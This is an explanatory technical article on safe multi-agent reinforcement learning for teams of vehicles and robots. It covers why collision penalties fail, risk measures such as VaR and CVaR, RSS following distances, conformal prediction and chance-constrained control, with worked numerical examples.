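# Safe reinforcement learning with risk constraints for teams of robots and vehicles

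## How robot teams learn, and why collision penalties do not keep them safe

In safe multi-agent reinforcement learning, a field between machine learning and control engineering, teams of robots, drones or vehicles learn by trial and error to act together. The methods aim to keep team members from hitting each other or leaving their lanes, both during training and once in use. Possible uses include package delivery, search and rescue, and road traffic in which cars exchange messages.

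*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) simulates 16 connected cars on a map of a roundabout at Neuweiler in Aachen, Germany. Each car is 4.6 m long and 2 m wide, may drive at up to 50 km/h, and follows a random route to one of the exits. Ten times a second, it picks a target speed and a steering angle. If one car is circulating in the ring when another approaches an entry, one of them has to give way, but no programmer has written a rule for which one.

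Each car is an agent, a member of the team with its own observations and actions. Five numbers describe its state (two for position, then heading, speed and steering angle), so the joint state of all 16 cars has 80 numbers. The joint action is the set of actions that all the cars take at one time step, here 32 numbers. A policy is the learned rule that maps a car's observations to its actions. In the roundabout, the policy is a neural network. All 16 cars use the same network, but they behave differently because they observe different things. The reward is a number that each car receives at every step. Xu and colleagues reward progress along the route and arrival at the exit, and they subtract penalties for collisions and for deadlocks, in which cars block each other.

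### The game and the training

The usual mathematical model for such a scene is the Markov game. It consists of a set of joint states, a set of actions for each of n agents, a transition rule and a reward for each agent, which may depend on every agent's action. The transition rule P(s′ | s, A) gives the probability that joint state s′ follows when the agents take the joint action A = (a₁, …, aₙ) in state s. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action. Each agent tries to maximise its expected sum of future rewards, E[Σ γᵗ Rᵢ(sᵗ, Aᵗ)], where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Xu and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

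No car observes the whole joint state. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) write the part of the state s that agent i observes, its local observation, as oᵢ = O(s; i). Their model is the special case of a Markov game in which agents observe only part of the state and share a single reward, whereas each car in the roundabout has its own reward.

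The simulator contains the full joint state, so training need not be limited to what each car can observe. Most methods therefore use centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the learning algorithm may use the joint state but each car runs the finished policy on its own observation alone. The meaning of "decentralised" varies in this literature. In *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reserve it for agents that do not communicate and call a team that exchanges messages "distributed", but they note that other researchers use the two words interchangeably.

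Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) trained the roundabout policies. It uses two neural networks, the policy and a critic that estimates how much discounted reward is still to come from a given joint state. In each round, the cars drive under the current policy, with some randomness so that they try new actions. For every action, the algorithm compares the reward that followed with the critic's estimate, then makes the action more probable in that situation if the outcome was better than expected and less probable if it was worse. The training objective does not reward changing a probability by more than a set ratio in one round (15% in the roundabout), so a lucky batch of driving cannot overturn the policy. The algorithm then corrects the critic, and the cars drive again. Xu and colleagues ran 500 rounds, each with 128 time steps in 32 parallel copies of the scene, or about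 57 hours of simulated traffic in total. The critic is needed only for training, so only the policy goes into the car.

### What counts as safe

Safety requirements are conditions on the joint state. For robots that must keep a distance r from each other, Garg and colleagues define the safe set as all joint states in which ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ > r for every pair i ≠ j, where pᵢ is the position of robot i. Cars need more detail because they are long and lanes are narrow. Xu and colleagues define a margin h for each requirement, which is nonnegative only if the rectangles of two cars are at least 10 cm apart, or if a car is at least 2 cm from the left or right edge of its lane. The safe set is then

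S = { x : hₑ(x) ≥ 0 for every requirement e }.

A car can check its lane margins using only its own state, but its distance to another car depends on the states of both.

A joint state in the safe set is safe at that moment, but a collision may already be unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h in a single lane, one metre behind a stationary car, has not hit anything, so the joint state is in the safe set. But at its maximum braking of 6 m/s², the car needs about 16 m to stop, so it will hit the car ahead. Much of the difficulty of safe control comes from this difference between states that are safe now and states from which the team can stay safe.

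### Why a penalty is not a guarantee

The obvious way to get safe behaviour from reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever cars collide. This reduces collisions but does not rule them out, because of how the learning works.

A penalty has no effect until a car incurs it. Xu and colleagues write that a policy that trains without any outside safeguard "learns to avoid collisions only by colliding". In a simulator, those collisions use up only computing time. Some policies trained with collision penalties and an additional penalty for a short time to collision, which is the time until two cars would meet if both kept their velocity. After the full 500 rounds, these policies still collided 0.86 times per kilometre on the map where they had trained. That figure includes contact with lane edges and counts a crash between two cars twice, but it is still far higher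 than a road authority would accept.

With a collision penalty, the learning algorithm will also favor a policy that causes collisions if its total return is high enough. Some published penalties are surprisingly small. *Microscopic Traffic Simulation by Cooperative Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained cars for a roundabout with a final reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for either crashing or running out of time. *Self-Awareness Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Road Traffic Junction Driving* (2022) gave a single car 0.5 for driving at top speed and −1 for a collision.

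*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) offers a test for such numbers. Take three trips: a crash, a car that never leaves its parking space, and a successful drive. Then look for the probability of success p at which the reward function makes the gamble of driving exactly as good as staying parked:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

Anyone who would accept that gamble accepts a crash risk of 1 − p. If success earns +1, parking 0 and a crash −1, the break-even point is a crash on every second trip. The final reward in the 2019 roundabout study comes out worse. A car that waits until time runs out gets −1, the same as a crash, so any attempt with some chance of success beats waiting. (The study also subtracted smaller amounts for failing to yield and for following too closely, which soften this result.)

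Very large collision penalties make training harder, although they can work in theory. Garg and colleagues cite a proof that some finite penalty is large enough for the *optimal* policy to satisfy the constraints, but training does not deliver the optimal policy. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) shows the difficulty with a calculation. If ordinary trips earn between −1 and 1 and an accident carries a penalty of r, the designer must set r much larger than 1/p to hold the accident probability to p. Otherwise the expected loss, p · r, is hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between trips. However, the variance of the return grows with p · r². For one accident in a million trips, a penalty of ten million is a reasonable choice, and the variance is then around 10⁸. The algorithm would need on the order of a hundred million trips to estimate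 the average return of one policy to within one point, which is as large as the difference between good and bad driving. Garg and colleagues report that too large a penalty often leads to poorer performance, which they attribute to this variance.

With moderate collision penalties, the designer must trade speed against safety. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019), combining a small penalty per action with collision penalties between −1 and −5 produced policies that ranged from faster and riskier to slower and safer. The designer has to train a policy to find out how fast and how safe a given penalty makes it.

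Penalties that apply only on contact also treat a near miss the same as a drive with ample room, as *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes. Many designers therefore penalise short distances or short times to collision as well, so that the algorithm gets feedback before a crash. But the outcome depends heavily on the thresholds chosen for these penalties. In *Beyond Safety Filtering*, Xu and Alrifaee (2026) trained small model cars for a simulated intersection and scored each policy by its exits minus its collisions in one minute, less a deduction for rough driving. They tried 20 combinations of thresholds for a time-to-collision penalty. The best scored 7.7, but the average was −2.3, so on average the collisions and rough driving outweighed the exits.

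Finally, a policy learns from the situations that occur in training, and it can fail on a different road layout or when moved from simulation to real vehicles. Without a filter, the policies of Xu and colleagues also collided on a map they had not seen. Safety can also decline as the team grows. Garg and colleagues describe navigation methods with collision penalties for which studies reported perfect safety in small groups, but violation rates above 3% with 8 agents in one study and with 20 in another.

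### What changes when there is a team

The two cars at the entry pass safely if either one goes and the other yields. If both go, they collide, and if both wait, they block the ring. Whether "enter now" is safe therefore depends on the joint action, and each car controls only its own part of it. This also makes the learning signal less clear. One of the rewards that Xu and colleagues tested penalizes both cars when the distance between them shrinks too fast, even if one did nothing unusual and the other cut in.

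*From Simulation to Real World Maneuver Execution using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which trained cars in simulated roundabouts, notes that when several learning agents share one environment, each agent's actions affect the states of the others. A gap that was safe to enter when the circulating cars tended to brake may no longer be safe after those cars have learned to hold their speed. The environment therefore keeps changing for each agent, and Yu and colleagues mention that agents which optimise their own rewards independently can become unstable even in very simple games. A critic that takes in the joint state helps with this during training, but it provides no guarantee if the agents later face a new mixture of behaviours.

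The number of pairs that could collide also grows faster than the team. A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 robots have 6 and 16 have 120. Suppose each pair had a one in a thousand chance of colliding during a run, independently of the others. The team of 4 would have a collision in 0.6% of its runs and the team of 16 in about 11%. In real traffic, fewer pairs are at risk at any moment, since cars on opposite sides of a roundabout cannot reach each other within a few seconds. The number of joint actions grows even faster than the number of pairs. If each of 16 cars can only accelerate, brake or hold its speed, there are 43 million joint actions at every step, too many to check one by one ten times a second.

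### Where a constraint can act, and what it can promise

If a penalty inside the reward is too weak, the safety requirement has to enter somewhere else. There are three places for it.

Engineers can build safety into the training objective by defining a cost separately from the reward, such as 1 for each collision. The algorithm then maximises reward while trying to keep the expected total cost below a limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, prefer this to a weighted sum of reward and cost, because the weights need tuning and do not guarantee that the policy meets the limit. The constraint shapes the policy, but it does not check each action before a robot or vehicle carries it out.

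A constraint can also be applied to each action just before execution. Suppose the policy proposes to enter the ring at 40 km/h, which would cause a collision. Xu and colleagues distinguish three remedies. Masking limits the policy to actions verified beforehand. Replacement swaps the proposed action for a verified one, such as full braking. Projection looks for the nearest safe action, perhaps entering at 30 km/h. All three need a model of how the vehicles move, and they protect the team only as well as that model fits. The 2016 driving paper had already concluded from its variance calculation that hard constraints belong outside the part that learns.

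The remaining place to add safety is exploration, the choice of what to try during training. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes methods that use outside knowledge to guide it. A cautious team might attempt only gaps slightly shorter than those it has already entered without trouble. The categories overlap in practice, because checking every action during training also limits exploration.

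Methods also differ in the strength of their guarantees. A hard guarantee means the joint state stays in the safe set at every time step. A probabilistic guarantee means a safety condition holds with at least a stated probability, for example, that 99% of runs have no collisions. An average guarantee means the expected cost, such as the mean number of collisions per run, stays below a limit.

The average is the easiest safety measure to misread. A team that has one collision every 100 runs and a team that has a 100-collision pile-up every 10,000 runs both average 0.01 collisions per run. Telling them apart takes a different risk measure, which is a rule for turning the distribution of possible harm into one number. A hard guarantee also has limits. The one that Xu and colleagues prove for their roundabout covers only the sampling instants, ten times a second. It also assumes that the cars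 move exactly as the model predicts, start from a state in which they can still avoid a collision, and exchange messages without loss or delay.

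## Measuring the risk of a joint action

A limit on risk needs a number to apply to. For a team, that number belongs to a joint action in a given joint state:

R(s, A) = ρ(C | s, A).

Here C is the cost, which measures the harm over the next few seconds or the rest of the run if the team takes joint action A in state s. The risk measure ρ turns the distribution of C into a single number. The choice of ρ can be stated in one line, but estimating the distribution of C requires a series of assumptions, and an error in any of them carries through to the risk estimate.

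### From measured positions to a distribution of harm

In the earlier roundabout example, one car waits to enter while another approaches in the ring. If the waiting car enters now and the circulating car holds its speed, they will be 4 m apart when they merge two seconds later.

Sensors give the cars' present positions only approximately. Suppose the error in each position estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 m. If the circulating car's average speed over the two seconds has a standard deviation of 1 m/s, predicting its position at the merge adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 m. The variances of independent errors add, so the clearance has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5² + 2²) ≈ 2.1 m, nearly all of it from the prediction.

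The designer must also decide which event counts as harm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of harm is about 3% when harm means contact and about 17% when it means any clearance below 2 m. Both figures apply only to one joint action. If the circulating car slows down enough to leave 8 m of clearance, the probability of contact drops below 0.01%.

The next step is to measure how severe a collision is. If the cost grows with the square of the impact speed, as the energy does, a side impact at 50 km/h has 100 times the cost of a touch at 5 km/h. A simpler choice is to assign every collision a cost of 1, which treats the two as equal.

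Finally, the model has to combine collision probabilities across many pairs of cars and many time steps. Their sum is an upper bound on the probability of at least one collision, however the events depend on each other, but the bound can be very loose. With a 3% probability at each of 20 consecutive steps, the sum is 60%. But cars that overlap at one step usually overlap at the next, so the true probability may be close to 3%. The alternative is to score each run by its worst moment and study how that score varies over many runs. This avoids assumptions about how time steps depend on each other, but it requires a lot of runs.

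### Predicting the other agents

Prediction causes most of the error, so the choice of prediction model matters most. A worst-case model assumes the other car may do anything within its physical limits. If it can brake or accelerate at 4 m/s², its possible positions after two seconds span 16 m, and the car at the entry has to wait. Taken literally, such a model rules out driving altogether. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car on a multi-lane highway with other cars on every side. It cannot guarantee that the others won't hit it, and it can avoid such situations only by staying parked. Usable worst-case models therefore assume limits on what other drivers will reasonably do, and their guarantees hold only while drivers respect those limits.

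A probability distribution, like the one in the roundabout calculation, excludes fewer safe actions because it gives little weight to extreme behaviour. However, its assumed shape can be wrong. A driver who will either yield or not has two likely positions two seconds from now, but a single normal distribution peaks between them, where the car will almost never be. The assumed shape is also supported by the least data for rare events, which are the ones that matter for safety.

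Learned predictors are neural networks trained on recorded or simulated traffic to estimate future paths. They can capture driving behavior that a constant-speed model misses, such as braking for a merging car. Their errors come partly from randomness in the traffic, which more data cannot remove, and partly from situations that were rare in training, where the network's output may be badly wrong.

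Teammates can also send each other their plans by radio. A plan replaces the guess about a teammate's intention, and the remaining uncertainty comes from how closely the sender follows the plan and how old the message is. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m during a delay of a tenth of a second. Pedestrians and ordinary cars send no plans, so the team still needs another model for them. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) points out that robots which exchange measurements and intermediate results can have strongly dependent errors. Adding variances as if the errors were independent then gives the wrong answer.

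### Time to collision and the safe following distance

Some widely used safety measures skip the probabilities. One is time to collision. For two cars in one lane that keep their velocity, it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

TTC = d / (v_r − v_f) if the rear car is faster, and infinite otherwise.

When a car at 50 km/h is 20 m behind a car at 30 km/h, the time to collision is 3.6 s. The measure needs only current positions and velocities, so it is convenient to use as a penalty in the reward. But two cars driving one metre apart at 50 km/h have an infinite time to collision until the front car brakes. In a roundabout, where every car is turning, the measure produces false alarms because it extrapolates each car's path in a straight line.

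Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, takes braking into account. It asks how large the gap must be if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as b_max. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a_max during its response time τ and only then brakes, at a rate of at least b_min. The minimum gap is the stopping distance of the rear car minus that of the front car, or zero if the difference is negative:

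d_min = max{ 0, v_r·τ + ½·a_max·τ² + (v_r + a_max·τ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max) }.

Take two cars at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a response time of 0.5 s, a_max = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car needs 6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 = 34.9 m to stop and the front car 12.1 m, so the minimum gap is about 23 m. If a radio message from the front car shortened the response time to 0.1 s, the minimum gap would be about 14 m.

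When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder once the response time has passed, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which follows this rule never hits the car ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems, to formalise the rule for driving along a lane and prove that it prevents collisions.

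The basic proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses. A larger b_max covers more real drivers but lengthens the gap. With an infinite b_max, the rear car must treat every car ahead as stationary, and the gap in the example grows to 35 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to settle on reasonable values.

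The rule also works for more than two cars. Each neighbour sets an upper limit on a car's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all, so a car never has to search through joint actions. This depends on defining the rule carefully, because if it also required a car to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, a car could have to brake and accelerate at once. RSS classes a situation as safe or dangerous but has no scale of harm, so it cannot compare a policy that causes many scrapes with one that causes a rare pile-up.

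### Reducing the harm to one number

Comparing the risk of two policies requires a risk measure, and the choice of measure can reverse the result. Suppose a team tests two policies for 100 runs each. Under policy A, 95 runs have a cost of 0, four have a cost of 10 and one has a cost of 100. Under policy B, 90 runs have a cost of 0 and ten have a cost of 14.

The mean cost, E[C], is 1.4 for both policies. The violation probability, P(C > 0), is the share of runs with any harm, and a chance constraint limits it. Value at risk (VaR) at level β is the smallest cost z for which P(C ≤ z) ≥ β. At the 95% level, it is the smallest cost that at least 95 of 100 runs do not exceed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the same level is the average cost over the worst 5% of runs. Of policy A's worst five runs, four cost 10 and one costs 100, so its CVaR is (4 × 10 + 100) / 5 = 28.

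| Risk measure | Policy A | Policy B | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 1.4 | 1.4 | Equal |
| Violation probability | 5% | 10% | A |
| VaR at 95% | 0 | 14 | A |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 28 | 14 | B |

Policy A causes harm half as often as the other policy, but one of its runs is a disaster. VaR does not reflect the disaster because it lies beyond the 95% mark, and the violation probability counts it the same as any other collision. CVaR accounts for it, although the result depends on the fraction of runs averaged. Both policies average 14 over the worst 10% of runs, but A averages 100 over the worst 1%.

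The usual textbook formula for CVaR needs some care with examples like this one. Ghaemi, Jamshidi and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a review of 59 studies, define it as the mean of all costs at or above VaR. For policy A, VaR is 0, so that definition averages all 100 runs and gives 1.4. The definition works for continuous costs but fails when many runs have exactly the same cost. Eldeeb, Sifaou and colleagues (2024), in *Conservative and Risk-Aware Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, who plan flight paths for drones that collect sensor data, also write CVaR as an average of quantiles. Their version concerns low rewards. For high costs it becomes

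CVaR_β(C) = 1/(1 − β) · ∫ VaR_u(C) du, with u running from β to 1.

For policy A at β = 0.95, this is (0.04 × 10 + 0.01 × 100) / 0.05 = 28, as it should be.

Checking VaR separately for each part of a team can also miss risk to the team as a whole. Suppose two pairs of cars each have an independent 4% chance of a collision with a loss of 100. At the 95% level, VaR is 0 for each pair. But there is a 7.8% chance that at least one pair collides, so VaR for the two together is 100. CVaR avoids this problem because the CVaR of a total never exceeds the sum of the CVaRs of its parts. Here it is 80 for each pair and about 103 for both. Ghaemi and colleagues explain that this is one of the properties that make CVaR a "coherent" risk measure, which VaR is not. Coherence also makes CVaR easier to use in optimisation, including when training a team.

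The drawback of CVaR is that estimating it takes a lot of data. Policy A's figure of 28 rests mostly on a single disastrous run. A fresh set of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing no such disaster, and A would then probably look better than B on all four measures. Estimating the risk of deaths takes far more data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate for human drivers at about one fatal accident per million hours. They calculate that testers would have to drive some 30 billion miles to show that an automated car is a thousand times safer, and start again after every change to the driving software.

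### How the model goes wrong

A risk measure cannot correct for a wrong probability distribution. A predictor is miscalibrated if its probabilities do not match how often things happen. In the roundabout example, if the circulating car's speed is actually uncertain by 2 m/s rather than 1 m/s, the probability of contact is 16% rather than 3%, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. Cherenson and Panagou found a comparable error in simulations of ground robots and drones tracking a moving target. The target was frequently outside the ellipse that the robots' tracking software drew around each estimate to show its uncertainty.

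A predictor can also be accurate in one place but not in another. *When Environments Shift* (2026) cites changes in traffic density, road visibility and social norms as reasons a guarantee may no longer hold after deployment.

The hardest errors to handle are those the team causes itself by changing how other road users behave. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this an "endogenous distribution shift". A controller becomes more cautious to allow for uncertain predictions, the surrounding agents respond, and the predictions no longer match their behaviour. For example, if a team starts to leave larger gaps, other drivers may cut into them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue against relying on simulators for the same reason. Suppose a simulator reproduces one policy's accident rate to within one in a billion. A new policy might, once in a hundred million times, make an odd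 manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not model that confusion, and testing it against the old policy would not reveal the omission.

### Learning how other drivers react

One response is to build other drivers' reactions into the predictor. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a single controlled vehicle in simulated traffic, so its results concern interaction with other drivers but not the coordination of a team. A set of neural networks predicts the next state and the cost of each action, and the spread of their predictions indicates how uncertain they are. The method does not solve a game for an equilibrium but uses "K-level reasoning", in which a driver at each level expects the others to reason one level below. The network at each level receives the predictions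 from the level below as extra inputs.

The risk of an action is then

f = 0.9 · ĉ + 0.1 · σ̂,

where ĉ is the predicted cost and σ̂ the uncertainty, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Differences in speed between the vehicles increase σ̂. Training maximises reward while it tries to keep the expected f at or below 0.5. When uncertainty is high, the networks predict fewer steps ahead, and a further network treats the surrounding vehicles as closer than they appear. In testing, the vehicle adds random noise to an action if its predicted collision risk is high. This offers much less protection than replacing the action with a verified one.

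Hu and colleagues tested the method in six scenarios, from an unprotected left turn to emergency stops on a highway. On a long mixed route with intersections, a roundabout and a highway, it had collisions in 5% of test runs, compared with 12% for the best competing learning method, 24% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 32% for a rule-based driver model. In dense traffic at two signalled intersections, the new method and the rule-based model both had a collision rate of 3%. These figures come from the results table; the paper's text gives lower ones. On the long route, the full method had a collision rate of 6% late in training. Removing K-level reasoning raised this rate by 5%, and removing both K-level reasoning and the adjustable prediction horizon raised it by 7.5%, presumably in percentage points.

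So modelling the interaction seems to help. But f is not a probability, and the threshold of 0.5 does not correspond to a particular collision rate, so a vehicle that crashes on one trip in 20 can still meet it.

### Correcting the predictions with data

Conformal prediction, by contrast, works with any predictor, good or bad, and uses recorded runs to measure its error. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a car and a pedestrian. The predictor forecasts the pedestrian's path, and each recorded run's score is the largest distance between the forecast and the actual path at any moment. With N runs and a permitted failure rate α, the method sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉. For 100 runs and α = 10%, that is the 91st score. A tube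 around the forecast with this score as its radius will contain the pedestrian's whole path in a new run with a probability of at least 90%, and the car can add the radius to its safety distance.

The method makes no assumption about the distribution of the errors, though a poor predictor produces a wide tube. It does assume that the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that their order could be shuffled without changing the probabilities. The 90% is also an average over possible sets of recorded runs, so an unlucky set can give a radius that is too small. Cherenson and Panagou therefore ask for 90% coverage with 90% confidence in the calibration. With 300 recorded missions, this requires using the 278th score instead of the 271st, which the basic rule would use.

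A change of policy breaks the exchangeability. If the car used to approach slowly and now accelerates, the old recordings no longer describe how pedestrians will behave. New recordings give a new radius, which changes the car's plan, which changes the pedestrians' behaviour again. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with this by bounding the reaction. They assume that a small change in the car's controls can shift the pedestrian's path only by a limited amount, and they add that amount to the radius before the car uses the new plan. If the recordings give a radius q that is no larger than the current radius r, the safe new radius is

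r_new = (q + κ·r) / (1 + κ),

where κ, which must be below 1, measures how strongly a change in the radius acts back on itself through the car's plan and the pedestrian's reaction.

In a simulation with one controlled quadcopter among five others, the radius began at a very cautious 8 m. The first recordings gave q = 1.31 m, and with κ = 0.6 the new radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 ≈ 3.8 m. After five rounds it was about 1 m. The proof that the radius converges requires κ below one third, so it does not guarantee the convergence observed here. None of the methods in this test had a collision, even without the correction. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had also learned to avoid collisions.

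The result was clearer for the car and the pedestrian. The target was for 90% of the pedestrian's paths to stay inside the tube, with 1,000 runs per round. When the car recalibrated every round but ignored the pedestrian's reaction to its new plan, the share fell to almost zero in the early rounds. When the car corrected for that reaction, the share stayed at the target. Binny also recalibrates repeatedly, in simulations with two and three agents, and reports success rates up to 9.6% higher than those of other conformal methods.

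In both these studies, the controller does not command the other agents. Cherenson and Panagou extend the idea to a cooperating team. Their method gives each mission one score per class of robot, such as drones or ground vehicles, rather than one per robot, because the robots in a mission influence each other. The designer decides how many robots of a class may exceed the error bound, and the score is the largest error among the rest. Only the missions have to be independent of each other. The robots compute the scores by exchanging messages with their neighbours, without a central computer. An added margin again covers the change in behaviour after each update.

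One simulation had 24 robots in four groups, each with three ground vehicles and three drones that kept a formation while avoiding obstacles. The method was calibrated on the error in each robot's predicted acceleration, so the 90% coverage target refers to that error and not directly to collisions. Over ten updates with 300 missions each, coverage stayed above 90% for both ground vehicles and drones. A version that ignored the effect of its own updates fell below the target after the first update, and a smaller share of its robots avoided hitting obstacles. When each robot calibrated its own margin and ignored changes in the others' margins, coverage for the drones fell below 90% after the fifth update.

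## Limits on the probability of a collision

Once an engineer can estimate the probability that a joint action leads to a collision, the simplest way to use the estimate is to limit it with a chance constraint. A limit of 1% can be much stricter when it covers the whole team for the whole run than when it covers one pair of robots at one moment.

### One pair or the whole team

An individual chance constraint covers one pair at one time step:

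P(‖pᵢᵗ − pⱼᵗ‖ ≥ r) ≥ 1 − δ, for every pair i < j and every step t.

Here pᵢᵗ is the position of robot i at step t, r is the minimum distance and δ is the permitted probability of a violation. A joint chance constraint moves the words "for every pair and every step" inside the probability:

P(‖pᵢᵗ − pⱼᵗ‖ ≥ r for every pair i < j and every step t) ≥ 1 − δ.

The operator of a warehouse usually cares about the joint version, since one collision anywhere can stop the work.

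Ten robots form 45 pairs. If each pair has a 1% chance of colliding, the chance of at least one collision in the team can be as high as 45%, the sum over all pairs. It would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 36% if the pairs were independent, and could be as low as 1% if a single cause, such as a positioning failure that affects every robot, produced all the collisions together. If it isn't known how the collisions are related, a limit of 1% per pair guarantees only that the team's chance of a collision is at most 45%.

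Risk allocation divides the team's joint allowance δ for the probability of a collision into individual allowances δᵢⱼ, one for each pair, that add up to no more than δ. If every pair stays within its allowance, the joint constraint holds, because the probability of any collision is at most the sum of the pairs' probabilities. For a team allowance of 1% divided equally among 45 pairs, each pair is allowed 0.01 / 45 ≈ 0.022%.

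The allowance must also be divided across time steps. A run of 100 steps has 4,500 combinations of pair and step, which leaves 0.00022% for each. This is very cautious, since a single violation usually lasts several steps.

### From a probability to a distance

With a known error distribution, a controller can enforce a chance constraint by keeping a larger distance. Suppose the estimated positions of two robots are a distance m apart. The error in their relative position, measured along the line between the two estimates, follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The true separation along that line is then below r with probability Φ((r − m) / σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives

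m ≥ r + σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − δ).

Sideways errors cannot invalidate the guarantee, because two robots at least r apart along one line are at least r apart overall. The standard deviation σ describes the error in the robots' relative position. If each robot's position has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.07 m, σ is √2 × 0.07 ≈ 0.1 m.

For r = 0.5 m and σ = 0.1 m, the required mean distances are as follows.

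| Limit | Allowance per pair and step | Normal quantile | Required mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for each pair | 5% | 1.64 | 0.66 m |
| 1% for each pair | 1% | 2.33 | 0.73 m |
| 1% for all 45 pairs together | 0.022% | 3.51 | 0.85 m |
| 1% for all 45 pairs over 100 steps | 0.00022% | 4.59 | 0.96 m |

Dividing the allowance by 45 adds only 12 cm to the required distance between robots. This still matters in a dense crowd, because the floor space per robot grows with the square of the distance, here by about 35%. The margin is this small only because large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. If σ were really 0.15 m, two robots spaced 0.85 m apart would come closer than the minimum distance with a probability of about 1%, more than 40 times their allowance.

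Equal shares force close pairs to stay farther apart than necessary when most pairs are distant. Suppose only five of the 45 pairs are close. The engineer could give each of those five 0.19% and divide the remaining 0.05% among the other 40. The close pairs then must stay 0.79 m apart instead of 0.85 m. The distant pairs must stay 0.92 m apart, which they already do. But different pairs come close as the robots move, so the controller has to keep recalculating the shares. The system also has to track the total, because two robots that decide separately could both use the same share of the permitted risk.

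In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021) use a safe set with flat boundaries, like the walls, floor and ceiling of a room. They divide the permitted risk equally among the boundaries and apply the normal quantile to each share. They accept the resulting caution because an exact formula for the joint probability is hard to derive.

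### Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates

Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2019), in *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates*, apply the limit to the robots' commands instead of their distances. In their model, a robot's position changes according to

ẋᵢ = Fᵢ(xᵢ) + Gᵢ(xᵢ)uᵢ + wᵢ,

where uᵢ is the command and wᵢ a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The robots measure each position with an error vᵢ. Both wᵢ and vᵢ stay within known bounds. For robots with safety radii Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the safety margin is

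h = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² − (Rᵢ + Rⱼ)².

A control barrier function limits how fast this margin, h, can shrink, and the limit falls to zero as the margin does. The constraint is ḣ + γh ≥ 0, where the constant γ sets how quickly the robots may approach each other.

When the two robots' positions are known exactly, this condition is a linear inequality in their commands. Uncertainty in the positions makes the coefficients of the inequality random, so a given pair of commands satisfies it only with some probability. Luo and colleagues require that probability to be at least a chosen level, such as 90%.

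The method turns this into a fixed limit using the 10th and 90th percentiles of the difference between the two robots' positions in each coordinate. The controller uses whichever percentile is closer to zero, so it treats the robots as closer together than they probably are. If zero lies between the percentiles, the robots may overlap in that coordinate, and the controller uses zero. A constant calculated from the error bounds accounts for the disturbances. The result is again a linear inequality, but without random coefficients.

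For example, two robots, each with a radius of 0.2 m, approach each other along a line and measure a distance of 1 m. Each position error is uniform within ±0.1 m, nothing disturbs the motion, and γ is 1 per second. If the measurement were exact, the robots could close the gap at up to (1² − 0.4²) / (2 × 1) = 0.42 m/s. A required probability of 90% lowers the limit to 0.35 m/s, because the true distance is at least 0.89 m with that probability. A required probability of 100% lowers it to 0.30 m/s, the limit for the worst-case distance of 0.8 m.

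At every step, the controller solves a quadratic program. It looks for the commands u that minimise

Σᵢ ‖uᵢ − uᵢ*‖²

while they satisfy the inequality for every pair and respect each robot's maximum command. Here uᵢ* is the command that the robot's existing controller proposes. If the proposals are already safe enough, they go through unchanged.

This version needs a central computer. The decentralised version splits the inequality for each pair of robots into two parts, and each robot enforces one. If the shares are fixed in advance, for example at one half each, the robots do not have to communicate, but they behave more cautiously. In extreme cases no command satisfies all of a robot's limits, and the robots then brake to a standstill and can end up blocking each other.

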